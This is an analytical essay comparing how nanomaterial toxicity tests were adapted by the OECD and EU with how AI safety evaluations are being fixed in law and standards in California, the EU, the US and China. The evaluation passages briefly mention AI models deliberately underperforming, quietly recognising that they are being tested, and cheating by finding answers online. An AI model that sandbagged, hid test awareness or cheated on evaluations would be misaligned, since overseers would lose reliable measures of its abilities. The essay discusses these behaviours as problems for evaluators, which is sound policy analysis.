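*Carbon Nanotubes Interference with Luminescence-Based Assays* describes a 2006 study in which Wörle-Knirsch and colleagues added nanotubes to human lung cells. The MTT assay indicated a toxic effect of almost 60%, but four other tests found hardly any effect. Under an electron microscope, the researchers saw deposits from the MTT assay attached to the nanotubes.

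Suni, Valkama and Peltola (2025), in *Save Your Tears for the Toxicity Assays*, repeated the check without any cells. They mixed nanotubes with the coloured products of MTT and five similar dyes, spun the nanotubes out and measured how much colour remained. With 5 milligrams of nanotubes per millilitre, an average of 48% of the colour remained after three hours for single-walled nanotubes and 36% for multi-walled ones. Under the ISO standard, these readings would have classed the nanotubes as toxic, even though there were no cells to harm. With a tenth as much, the readings were 87% and 82% after three hours, which would have passed, but they fell to 68% and 58% after a day.

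Most laboratory studies use lower concentrations, between 0.001 and 0.4 milligrams per millilitre, so the error in a typical study is probably smaller. But researchers could not detect it from the results, because adding more nanotubes lowers the reading further, as adding more of a real poison would, and repeat tests agree with one another.

The usual control would not detect this either. Laboratories often fill some wells with particles and fresh dye but no cells, to check whether the particles add colour. Without living cells there is no coloured product to remove, so these wells can't show whether the particles remove it. To test for removal, a laboratory has to add the finished product by hand, as Suni and colleagues did.

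The discovery did little to discourage use of the test. Suni and colleagues searched the literature on carbon nanomaterials and found that toxicity studies involving MTT increased more than eightfold between 2008 and 2023, while studies involving other common tests stayed fairly flat. Some of the MTT studies may have checked for interference or mentioned the test only to criticise it. Switching to another dye doesn't fully solve the problem, because WST-1, one of the tests that had seemed sound in 2006, also lost colour in the 2025 experiment.

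### Particles that never reach the target

Dye-binding produces false alarms, but other tests can miss real hazards, which is more dangerous. The Ames test (OECD Guideline 471) looks for chemicals that cause mutations. It uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make an amino acid they need. If a chemical causes a mutation that restores this ability, the bacteria with that mutation grow into colonies, which the technician counts.

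A substance has to get inside a bacterium to cause a mutation directly, and particles have trouble passing through the cell wall. The European Food Safety Authority therefore advises against using the Ames test for nanomaterials in its 2021 *Guidance on risk assessment of nanomaterials*. A 2012 review, *In vitro genotoxicity testing strategy for nanomaterials*, found 19 published studies that had used the test on nanomaterials, 17 of them with negative results. The materials in those 17 studies may be harmless to DNA, or the particles may have stayed outside the bacteria, and the colony counts do not show which.

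A companion document from the same authority, *Guidance on technical requirements for regulated food and feed product applications*, advises regulators not to disregard a positive result, since the particles may release harmful dissolved material or damage DNA from outside the cell. For new studies, the authority recommends mammalian cells. It also wants laboratories to check whether the particles entered the cells, especially when the result is negative.

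Tests on live animals can also miss damage if they examine the wrong tissue. One official test looks for micronuclei, small fragments of chromosome outside a cell's nucleus, in red blood cells that form in the bone marrow. *Current status and future challenges of genotoxicity OECD Test Guidelines for nanomaterials* (Doak, Andreoli and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of Mitsui-7, the only multi-walled nanotube officially classified as a possible human carcinogen. Researchers put a single dose into the lungs of mice. A day later they found more micronuclei than normal in the lung cells, but no significant increase in the red blood cells of the same animals. A laboratory that followed the standard method and looked only at blood or marrow would have reported a negative result.

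Laboratories guard against such failures with a positive control, a substance known to cause the damage. The Mitsui-7 researchers used a soluble chemical, which produced micronuclei in both tissues, so the blood test seemed to be working. Another team used particles of tungsten and cobalt as the control, and these caused damage only in the lung. A soluble control shows that the test can detect a chemical that reaches the marrow, but not whether particles get there.

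Some guidelines had documented limits. Guideline 487, a test for micronuclei in cultured cells, excluded insoluble materials from its scope, and most nanomaterials of concern are insoluble or nearly so. An OECD expert panel concluded in 2013 that the test needed adapting for nanomaterials. The OECD published preliminary guidance in September 2022 and was still validating the adapted test in 2025.

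*Predicting skin irritation, corrosion, and sensitization potential of nanomaterials* (Lautan, Chen and Cheng, 2026) reports the results of official tests on five kinds of nanoparticle. The tests on laboratory-grown human skin, including the corrosion test that became Guideline 431, gave reliable results. Tests for skin allergy, including KeratinoSens, gave conflicting or inconclusive results for titanium dioxide and nickel oxide. The skin models were less affected by interference, and their barrier resembles real skin more closely than a flat layer of cells does. Five materials are too few to support conclusions about all nanomaterials, but the difference in results is a good reason to judge each test separately.

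### Getting laboratories to agree

By the early 2010s, laboratories were publishing contradictory results for what seemed to be the same nanomaterials. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences funded a group of laboratories to find out why. Xia and colleagues describe a study in which eight laboratories received identical samples of seven materials and tested them on three types of cell. In the first phase, each laboratory used its own protocol.

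The results of the MTS assay, a close relative of MTT, varied widely, even between repeats in the same laboratory. Particles left in the wells interfered with the light reading, which was one cause of the variation. For the next phase, the laboratories agreed to spin each plate so that the particles sank, then move the clear liquid to a fresh plate before measuring it. They also changed how they prepared one of the cell types.

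The error between laboratories fell by 30% (95% confidence interval 5% to 51%) and the error within them by 40% (13% to 60%). These intervals are wide, so the true gains could have been small or large. The laboratories had also gained practice by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new protocol alone.

Better agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. Spinning the plate removes particles that block light, but it also removes any dye the nanotubes have already bound, so eight laboratories could agree on the same false reading. This probably didn't happen here, because the doses were at most 0.1 milligrams per millilitre and the nanotubes did not register as toxic. The study also found that the nanotubes, although they did not kill cells, made immune cells release a signal of inflammation that scientists have linked to lung disease. A laboratory that measured only cell death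 would have missed this, and no change to the MTS protocol could have detected it.

In a later European study, many laboratories failed to get consistently valid results even with a common protocol. Nelissen, Haase and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Quality in Nanoparticle-Induced Cytotoxicity Testing by a Tiered Inter-Laboratory Comparison Study*, sent 15 laboratories the same cells, serum, particles and written instructions for the MTS assay. Only four produced three valid runs with the toxic particle. Common problems included uneven numbers of cells in the wells, which can come from poor pipetting. The organisers then revised the instructions and held a training session. In the final round, all six participating laboratories produced three valid runs.

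Nelissen and colleagues describe reproducibility as largely improved, which is fair for the work within each laboratory. But between laboratories, the coefficient of variation for the toxic dose fell only from 26.8% to 23.0%, and it was 28.2% when the laboratories moved the liquid to a fresh plate before reading it. The laboratories that stayed to the end may also have been more committed than those that left.

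### A definition before a way to measure it

While scientists were working on the tests, the European Union had to decide which materials the rules would cover. In October 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition that laws on different products could share. Under that definition, a material is a nanomaterial if at least 50% of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

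Counting particles gives a very different answer from weighing them. A sample might contain 1,000 particles of 50 nanometres and one of 1,000 nanometres, all solid balls of the same substance. Because surface area grows with the square of the diameter and mass with its cube, the small particles make up 99.9% of the sample by number, about 71% by surface area and about 11% by mass.

| Measure | 1,000 small particles | One large particle | Nano share |
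|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Surface area (relative) | 1,000 × 50² = 2.5 million | 1,000² = 1 million | 71% |
| Mass (relative) | 1,000 × 50³ = 125 million | 1,000³ = 1,000 million | 11% |

This powder is mostly coarse material by weight, but almost all of its particles are nanoscale. A powder with equal numbers of the two sizes would just reach the 50% threshold, although the small particles would make up only about 0.01% of its mass.

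A good argument for counting particles is that the small ones might pass from the lungs into the blood, and a limit based on mass could overlook millions of them. But in 2011 laboratories had no validated method of counting particles across the whole size range in every kind of material. The definition also requires them to count the single particles inside each clump, which can make a large difference. For the titanium dioxide powder that Xia and colleagues used, an electron microscope gave a size of 24 nanometres, well inside the range. Measuring scattered light in water gave 209 nanometres, well outside it, because that method measures whole clumps.

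Missing some of the smallest particles can also change a material's legal status. If a powder contains 600 particles of 20 nanometres for every 400 of 150 nanometres, 60% of its particles are nanoscale and it falls under the definition. A laboratory whose instrument misses half of the small particles will count 300 nanoscale particles out of 700, or 43%, and conclude that the powder is not a nanomaterial.

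Other governments avoided the 50% threshold. China adopted the ISO definition, which sets no minimum share of small particles. The EPA decided not to define the term and reviews chemicals with nanoscale structures. These approaches require less capable instruments, but companies are less certain which products the rules cover. The Commission kept the 50% threshold when it revised its recommendation in 2022.

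### Seventeen years of revisions

The OECD set up a working party on nanomaterials in 2006 and started a testing programme the following year. Its preliminary review of its test guidelines, published in 2009, found that many applied to nanomaterials, some with conditions. Others were inadequate because laboratories could not yet reliably measure, dose, deliver or track the particles.

Nineteen governments shared the testing of 11 materials in the programme, which ended in 2013. The OECD made the data public. OECD's *Evaluation of In Vitro Methods for Human Hazard Assessment* later reviewed the results to see which cell tests had worked and which needed changes. The programme also led to guidance in 2012 on preparing samples and measuring doses.

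In its *Recommendation of the Council on the Safety Testing and Assessment*, adopted on 19 September 2013, the OECD's governing council asked governments to apply the existing guidelines to nanomaterials, "adapted as appropriate", and to revise those guidelines in the light of experience. A recommendation isn't legally binding, but the OECD expects its members to do their best to follow it.

The revisions, listed in a progress report by the OECD (2025), took much longer. In 2017 the OECD completed Guideline 318, a test of whether particles stay dispersed in water like that found in the environment. In 2018 it updated Guidelines 412 and 413, in which animals breathe a substance for 28 or 90 days. Guideline 124 on surface area and Guideline 125 on particle size followed in 2022.

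To predict whether a chemical will build up in living things, toxicologists usually shake it with water and an oily alcohol and measure how much dissolves in each. That measurement makes no sense for insoluble particles, so Guideline 126, completed in 2023, measures how strongly they repel water instead.

On 2 July 2026 the OECD published two more test guidelines, as Bergeson and Hutton (2026) report in *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials*. Guideline 127 measures dustiness, or how readily a powder gets into the air when someone handles it. Guideline 322 measures how much of a nanomaterial dissolves in the environment and how fast. On 10 August the OECD added guidance on toxicokinetics, the study of where a substance goes in the body. Laboratories need this information to tell whether particles reach the bone marrow. But according to Nanotechnology Now's *OECD Posts Guidance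 Document on Toxicokinetics to Accommodate Testing of (Nano)particles*, the guidance covers simple, roughly round particles, which leaves out long nanotubes such as Mitsui-7.

Much of this work depended on efforts outside the OECD's normal process. The Malta Initiative, a voluntary network that began in 2017, brings together European governments, the European Commission, industry associations and campaign groups to get nanomaterial guidelines written. NanoHarmony, an EU project that ran from 2020 to 2023, supported documents on eight nano-specific measurements.

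*Setting off on the right path* (Pohl, Morel and colleagues, 2025), by members of the NanoHarmony project, explains why such help was necessary. Universities reward scientists for publishing new methods, not for spending years turning an existing one into a guideline. Research grants and short-term contracts usually end before the OECD has finished commenting on a draft. Only a country's national coordinator can propose a guideline, and many scientists don't know whom to approach. The paper's evidence comes mainly from surveys and workshops with people who chose to take part, but it matches Harrill's account of lost funding and staff in the validation of ordinary tests.

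In March 2024 the Malta Initiative published a list of what was still missing, based on a survey of 31 experts. It scored each need by the formula

score = (*a* + *b* + *c*) × *d*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* rate its relevance to test guidelines, regulation and industry from 1 to 3, and *d* is 3 for work that would take up to three years, 2 for four to six years and 1 for longer. The highest possible score is 27. Preparing and measuring stable dispersions of particles in liquid got exactly 27. Fifteen years after the 2009 review, the most urgent item was still part of the dosing problem. The formula favours quick work, however. A need with full marks for relevance scores only 9 if it would take more than six years, so a low score doesn't mean that a gap is unimportant.

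### Legal demands ahead of the methods

REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to submit safety data. The EU amended it in 2018, and since January 2020 companies have had to provide separate information on each nanoform, a version of a substance with its own size, shape and surface. This information includes the particles' surface treatment, shape and surface area, as well as their dustiness and how fast they dissolve.

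The table compares the dates of these demands with the dates of the OECD methods.

| Property | Legal demand | OECD method | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle size, by number | EU definition, October 2011 | Guideline 125, 2022 | About 11 years |
| Surface area | REACH, January 2020 | Guideline 124, 2022 | About 2 years |
| Dustiness | REACH, January 2020 | Guideline 127, July 2026 | 6½ years |
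| Dissolution in the environment | REACH, January 2020 | Guideline 322, July 2026 | 6½ years |
| Surface chemistry and coatings | REACH, January 2020 | Unfinished in August 2025 | At least 5½ years |

The 11-year delay is measured from a definition that was only a recommendation until particular laws adopted it. Measured from the REACH deadline, the delay for particle size was about two years. Guideline 125 describes several methods instead of choosing one, so laboratories can still get different sizes for the same powder. In other cases the method came first, since the OECD had finished Guideline 318 and the two inhalation guidelines before 2020.

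Sometimes a method existed before the OECD had a guideline for it. The European standards body CEN published several standards for measuring dustiness in 2019, the year before REACH required the information, and the OECD based Guideline 127 on them. Most of the delay for dustiness therefore came after scientists had worked out how to measure it. Companies could already use the CEN standards, but until 2026 governments elsewhere had no duty under Mutual Acceptance of Data to accept the results.

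Companies had less guidance for coatings. The EU and Germany told the OECD that companies are responsible for choosing the right guidelines and generating the data. Chemical law normally works this way, but the duty is hard to meet when officials haven't agreed on a method. This arrangement also lets a company choose whichever defensible method gives the most convenient answer.

### Was it right to adapt the old tests?

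The OECD's members had practical reasons for starting with the existing guidelines. The hazards were mostly the same, such as mutations, lung inflammation and fish deaths, and laboratories knew how to test for them. Writing a separate set of tests would have repeated decades of work and used many more animals. It would also have lost some of the savings from Mutual Acceptance of Data, which Pohl and colleagues put at about €309 million a year for all chemicals. Companies were already selling nanomaterials, and if regulators had refused all data until each test was validated for particles, they would have had almost no evidence for years, as EPA did with hormones.

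The evidence since 2013 partly supports that choice. The skin irritation and corrosion tests worked well for the particles Lautan and colleagues tested, and the inhalation tests needed to be updated but not replaced. Some toxicologists had argued early on that many of the supposedly new problems were already familiar from other substances. In the OECD's survey for its 2025 report, 14 of 15 respondents used the guidelines for nanomaterials or encouraged their use.

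Critics of this approach can argue that official status makes a flawed result harder to dismiss. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, governments must accept a study that followed the rules, even if the particles never entered the cells. Many of the corrections for nanomaterials are in guidance documents, which Mutual Acceptance of Data does not cover. A laboratory could follow an older guideline exactly, ignore the guidance on particles, and produce a negative result that looks as official as any other. An official who isn't an expert on particles may not know to give that result little weight.

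It is unclear how often this has affected a real decision. Nelissen and colleagues cite reviews that rejected 68% to 90% of published studies on nanomaterial toxicity, for reasons such as poor description of the particles. Most of those studies came from research laboratories that don't work to regulatory standards, so the figures can't be applied to the studies that companies submit. Still, 10 of the 15 respondents to the OECD survey thought the guidelines and guidance did not yet cover all the relevant areas. The respondents were the EU and only 14 of the 41 countries that follow the recommendation, and they may have been those most interested in the subject.

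On balance, adapting the guidelines was the right starting point, but "adapted as appropriate" left too much to each laboratory's judgment. The 2009 review had already sorted the guidelines into those that worked, those that worked under certain conditions and those that didn't. Regulators could have turned this into a rule that a negative result counts only if the laboratory shows that the particles reached the cells or tissue in question. The European Food Safety Authority now asks for something close to this. Regulators could also have required a check for interference in tests that rely on a dye, since the check takes a few extra wells on a plate.

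Keeping the 2009 review up to date would have helped as well. The recommendation lists it among the official tools for testing nanomaterials, and the OECD's chemicals committee can change that list without reopening the recommendation. The committee replaced other documents on the list in 2017 and 2023. In 2024, Australia, Germany and the EU called the review outdated and asked the OECD to update or delete it, but the original version was still on the list in 2025.

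## Which AI safety evaluations are being written into rules and standards?

The OECD struggled to update its guidelines partly because so many governments already depended on them, a problem most AI regulators don't have yet. Of the five things a rule can fix, the AI rules of late 2026 mainly fix reporting and the testing procedure, and leave each company to choose its own tests. The two exceptions are a Chinese national standard that sets public pass rates for chatbots and a US executive order that lets officials set a secret threshold for hacking skill.

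### State laws that hold companies to their own tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it takes account of national and international standards. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

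Lawmakers built on policies that companies had begun to write voluntarily, and did not name a test or set a threshold themselves. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in the first version, from August 2024, had capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop biological weapons.

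SB 53 gives these policies legal force, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The state could therefore in principle enforce xAI's limit on the MASK honesty test, although no state agency had to examine whether MASK measured the risk of losing control.

Companies must review their frameworks every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. This allows much faster revision than at the OECD, which took 21 years to delete its original LD50 method. Quick revision is useful when a test turns out to be poor, but it also lets a company drop a sound test that its next model would fail. The state receives the company's reasons but cannot veto the change.

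California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year from 2027, but it is not required to do the same for the tests. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One of those choices could be how much evidence officials expect when a company claims its tests are adequate.

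New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Incident reports could eventually help validate safety evaluations, because researchers can only find out whether a test predicts harm if someone records the harm, and ideally the near misses too.

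Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. Checking whether those tests measure danger is much harder, and an auditor would need some outside standard to judge them by. Auditors may well use whatever guidance already exists, which could turn a voluntary document into a practical requirement without any lawmaker deciding that it should be one.

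### Europe's missing protocols

The European Union makes the most direct legal demand for standardized testing. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category. Developers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could start fining companies in August 2026 for neglecting them.

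The wording implies that standardised protocols exist, but there is no public sign that the EU had officially adopted one by December 2026. The AI standards that the Commission requested from Europe's standards bodies in 2023 were for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, not for evaluating general-purpose models. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes, to which the EU belongs, issued guidance on evaluation that mentions the EU's general requirements but no official EU protocol. That omission is weak evidence that none had been adopted, but an adopted European standard would be hard to overlook because the EU lists such standards in its Official Journal.

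Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, the Act lets companies show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company that prefers another method has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

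Appendix 3 of that chapter sets the standard of evidence. *Best Practice*, the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, summarises it as requiring evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation is internally valid if its result reflects the model's behaviour in the test rather than a flaw such as leaked answers or too few questions, and externally valid if the result also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get a consistent result.

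External validity is the hardest of these three requirements to meet. A developer can rerun a test, publish its settings and search the training data for leaked questions. But to show that a score on a test such as MASK reflects how a model behaves in real use, the developer needs evidence from real use or a convincing imitation of it. The code gives examples of evidence that might count but sets no minimum amount. Companies submit their reports to the Commission's AI Office, so in practice that office will decide how much evidence is enough.

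Companies also have much freedom to choose their tests. The code lists several suitable methods, including benchmarks, adversarial testing and experiments on how much an AI model helps people do a dangerous task. It requires strong elicitation, which means trying hard to bring out a model's full capabilities, with precautions against a model that deliberately underperforms. But it names no test that every company must run, and each company defines its own tiers of risk.

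In the code, the EU described the evidence that a good test needs before choosing a test, which reverses the order the OECD followed in 1981. The EU's order is better. Although the requirement is vague, it puts the burden of proof on the developer and will not have to change when a benchmark becomes obsolete.

If there were a harmonised standard, a company that followed it would be presumed under Article 55 to have met the duties the standard covers, an advantage similar to Mutual Acceptance of Data. The company would then have little reason to pay for a better test. EU countries and the European Parliament can object to a flawed standard, and the Commission can withdraw it, but they would first have to agree that it was flawed, which could take a long time, as it has with the ISO method for cigarettes.

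### Guidance on running a test

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on procedure. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, which are sets of tasks that software can grade without a person judging each answer. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing a benchmark to suit a stated objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were still emerging.

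The draft became influential before it was final. On 13 February, while the American comment period was still open, the international network published a list of practices its members agreed on. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that this consensus reflected many of NIST's efforts, including the draft. The network's longer document, published in July, builds on NIST AI 800-2 and links to the January version.

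This is not improper, since the same experts work on both documents and neither is binding. But it means that agreement among ten governments does not amount to ten independent judgements that the practices work. If NIST's draft has a gap, the network's document probably has it too.

#### What the network agreed on

The July document is mainly for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. The network recommends that, before running anything, they decide why they are testing, define precisely what they want to measure and explain how the chosen tasks relate to it. They should also inspect the questions where they can, look for evidence on whether the benchmark predicts anything that matters, and record its limitations. The network warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. These are sensible precautions against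 the mistakes in the earlier chemical cases.

The vocabulary is not fully settled. The document includes a glossary, but its use of "evaluation" is not universal, according to a footnote. The network uses the word for a single set of tasks, while others call that a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole testing exercise.

Much of the document concerns elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do. Using the same prompt for every model can be unfair, because a prompt that works badly with one model gives a poor measure of that model's ability. The network therefore wants evaluators to keep the grading identical but lets them adapt the prompts when the aim is to find a model's best performance. It says they should adjust the prompts on one part of the benchmark and take the final score from another, so that the prompts aren't tailored to the scored questions. As a starting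 point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score.

This protection makes scores on a small benchmark much less precise. If an evaluator has 200 questions and keeps 50 for the final score, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 if all 200 were used. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. A regulator who wanted to set a pass mark for such a score would need a much larger set of questions.

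To make results easier to check, evaluators should also keep full logs, report uncertainty, and compare any automated grader with human judgements on a sample of answers. They should read transcripts for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and for signs that a model has recognised the test. The network adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure this.

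#### What it left out

The scope is narrow. The network left out alignment evaluations and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without an AI model's help. It also excluded tests of agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks, although it notes that many of its practices apply to these tests and refers readers to other guidance. The scope also excludes safeguard testing, assessment by domain experts, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results.

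An evaluator could follow every step and still have no official guidance on whether the score was alarming. Questions about loss of control depend largely on alignment evaluations, and questions about weapons depend partly on uplift studies. The network reasonably began by standardizing the work its members understand best. But regulators and auditors who want an official method may rely on automated capability tests because only those tests have one.

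The next documents will fill only some of these gaps. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British AI Security Institute's account of the network's meeting in Seoul, reports that members will turn to agents next. It also describes the French institute's advice to begin with the decision an evaluation will inform and ask which results would change it. This advice is close to the idea that a test is valid only for a stated use, and would be a natural first step towards guidance on interpretation.

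Software can standardize tests without any rule. The network recommends that evaluators use a shared framework such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, which come with many public benchmarks already installed. This saves work and reduces programming errors, but it also gives those benchmarks an advantage over better ones that evaluators would have to set up by hand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the British institute's tools.

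### Britain's plan for best practice

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023 but cannot compel companies to hand them over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that its access depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. If Britain adopted a strict standard, the institute might therefore lose some of the access it needs to develop better tests.

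On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a plan to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The plan followed a speech in which the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for secure development and appropriate transparency. AISI argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development.

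This sequence gives the institute time to learn which practices work before anyone makes them compulsory. It also risks a long wait without an interim rule, as in the EPA's endocrine programme. Britain has started to consider other protections. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, announced that the government would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. It also promised support for AI verification, which checks developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) added an agreement with Canada to share evaluation practices, explore coordinated evaluations and collaborate on technical standards. None of these announcements sets a test or a deadline for one.

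### A classified threshold in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives the US Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack, which helps explain why the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities.

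Being covered has mild consequences for a model's developer. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure find and fix weaknesses early. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

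The government finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Later that month, the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the spy agency with a leading role in the testing, did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

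Keeping such a test secret stops developers from training a model on its questions and avoids publishing difficult hacking tasks that could help attackers. Ring trials of chemical tests also depend on secrecy, but the organisers later reveal which substances they used, and outside reviewers can examine the data. Outsiders can't learn whether the American benchmark's tasks resemble real attacks, how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's abilities, or why the threshold is where it is.

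The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order's wording is a little less clear. Three departments develop the benchmark and the threshold together, and the director makes "such a determination" in consultation with other officials, which could mean setting the threshold, designating a model, or both. The worry holds on any of these readings, since no one outside the government has a role.

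The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and already work for the agencies concerned, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The proposal is practical and would keep the test secret. However, the review would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Department of War, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and they would be criticising their own customer if they criticised the benchmark.

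A mistake in this test would do limited harm for now. If the benchmark misses a dangerous model, the developer can release it on the same terms as before the order. If it flags a harmless one, a company that has volunteered may lose a month. Mistakes would matter much more if Congress later copied the threshold into a law restricting releases, because the law would then depend on a test that independent researchers had never been able to examine.

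In July 2026, NIST launched a separate testing platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform grades models in selected areas on data available nowhere else. Because the data is private, developers can't train on it, just as they can't train on the NSA's secret tasks.

NIST's AI centre, which wrote the draft guidance, has apparently also changed its name. In January it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October, an NSA press release (2026) referred to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

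### China's pass rates

China has the most fully specified public test, set out in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The standard took effect in November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but in practice companies use it to prepare the safety assessment that Chinese regulators expect before many chatbots can launch.

The standard lists 31 risks in a model's output. Some are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and others include discrimination, privacy violations, leaks of business secrets and inaccurate answers. The company builds three banks of questions and draws a sample from each.

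| What the questions check | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third check is well designed because a model that refuses every question fails it. Without it, a company could pass the other two by making its model refuse almost everything, much as a cigarette maker could lower its tar reading by diluting the smoke with air.

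A model that should fail can still reach the 90% mark by chance. If 89% of its answers to questions of this kind are acceptable, it will score at least 90% on about one in six random samples of 1,000 questions. A model can also pass despite giving unacceptable answers to every question about one risk. If the questions are spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk accounts for about 3% of them, so a model that passed everything else would score about 97%.

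A more serious problem is that the standard specifies the size and coverage of the question bank but not the questions. Two companies that both report 95% may have asked questions of very different difficulty. Writing easier questions takes less work than making a model safer, so the companies have the same kind of incentive that undermined the smoking machine, unless regulators test the models with their own questions.

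On the other hand, if the regulator's concern is that a chatbot will produce forbidden text, counting how often it does so is a fairly direct measurement. The main uncertainty is whether the test questions resemble what users will ask. xAI's old rule on loss of control needed a much longer chain of inference from test results to the risk. China has set its pass marks where validity is easiest to establish. The same pass marks would be much harder to justify for a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but most of the 31 risks do not concern such abilities.

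### Who can change the rules

The rules that specify the most are not always the hardest to revise. California's legislature would have to amend a statute to change what companies report, but a company can replace its own tests in a month. Officials can alter the American benchmark, the most secret of the tests, without telling anyone. That could keep it up to date, but outsiders could not tell whether a change had made it more accurate or only more convenient. China's standardization law calls for a review of each standard, generally at least every five years, which is very slow for AI, though it would be quick for toxicology.

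None of the rules sets an expiry date for a test. The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring continuing checks, because its validity requirements apply to each new evaluation and the tests must keep up with the state of the art. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must also encourage revision of the code as standards emerge.

| Rule or document | What it fixes | Evidence of validity required | How it can change |
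|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Procedure: "standardised protocols", none apparently adopted yet | Protocols must reflect the state of the art | EU legislation; harmonised standards can be added or withdrawn |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Procedure and standard of evidence | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, with no minimum amount of evidence | AI Office encourages revision as standards emerge |
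| California SB 53 | Reporting; companies choose tests and thresholds | None specified | Companies review frameworks yearly and explain material changes within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Reporting, from January 2027 | No common test to validate | State legislation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 | Depends on what auditors examine | State legislation |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Vocabulary and procedure for automated benchmarks; voluntary | Evaluators match the benchmark to a stated objective | Public comment closed in March 2026; NIST can revise the draft |
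| International network's best practice | Vocabulary and procedure for automated evaluations; voluntary | Evaluators justify the link between test and construct | Members plan further documents, with agents next |
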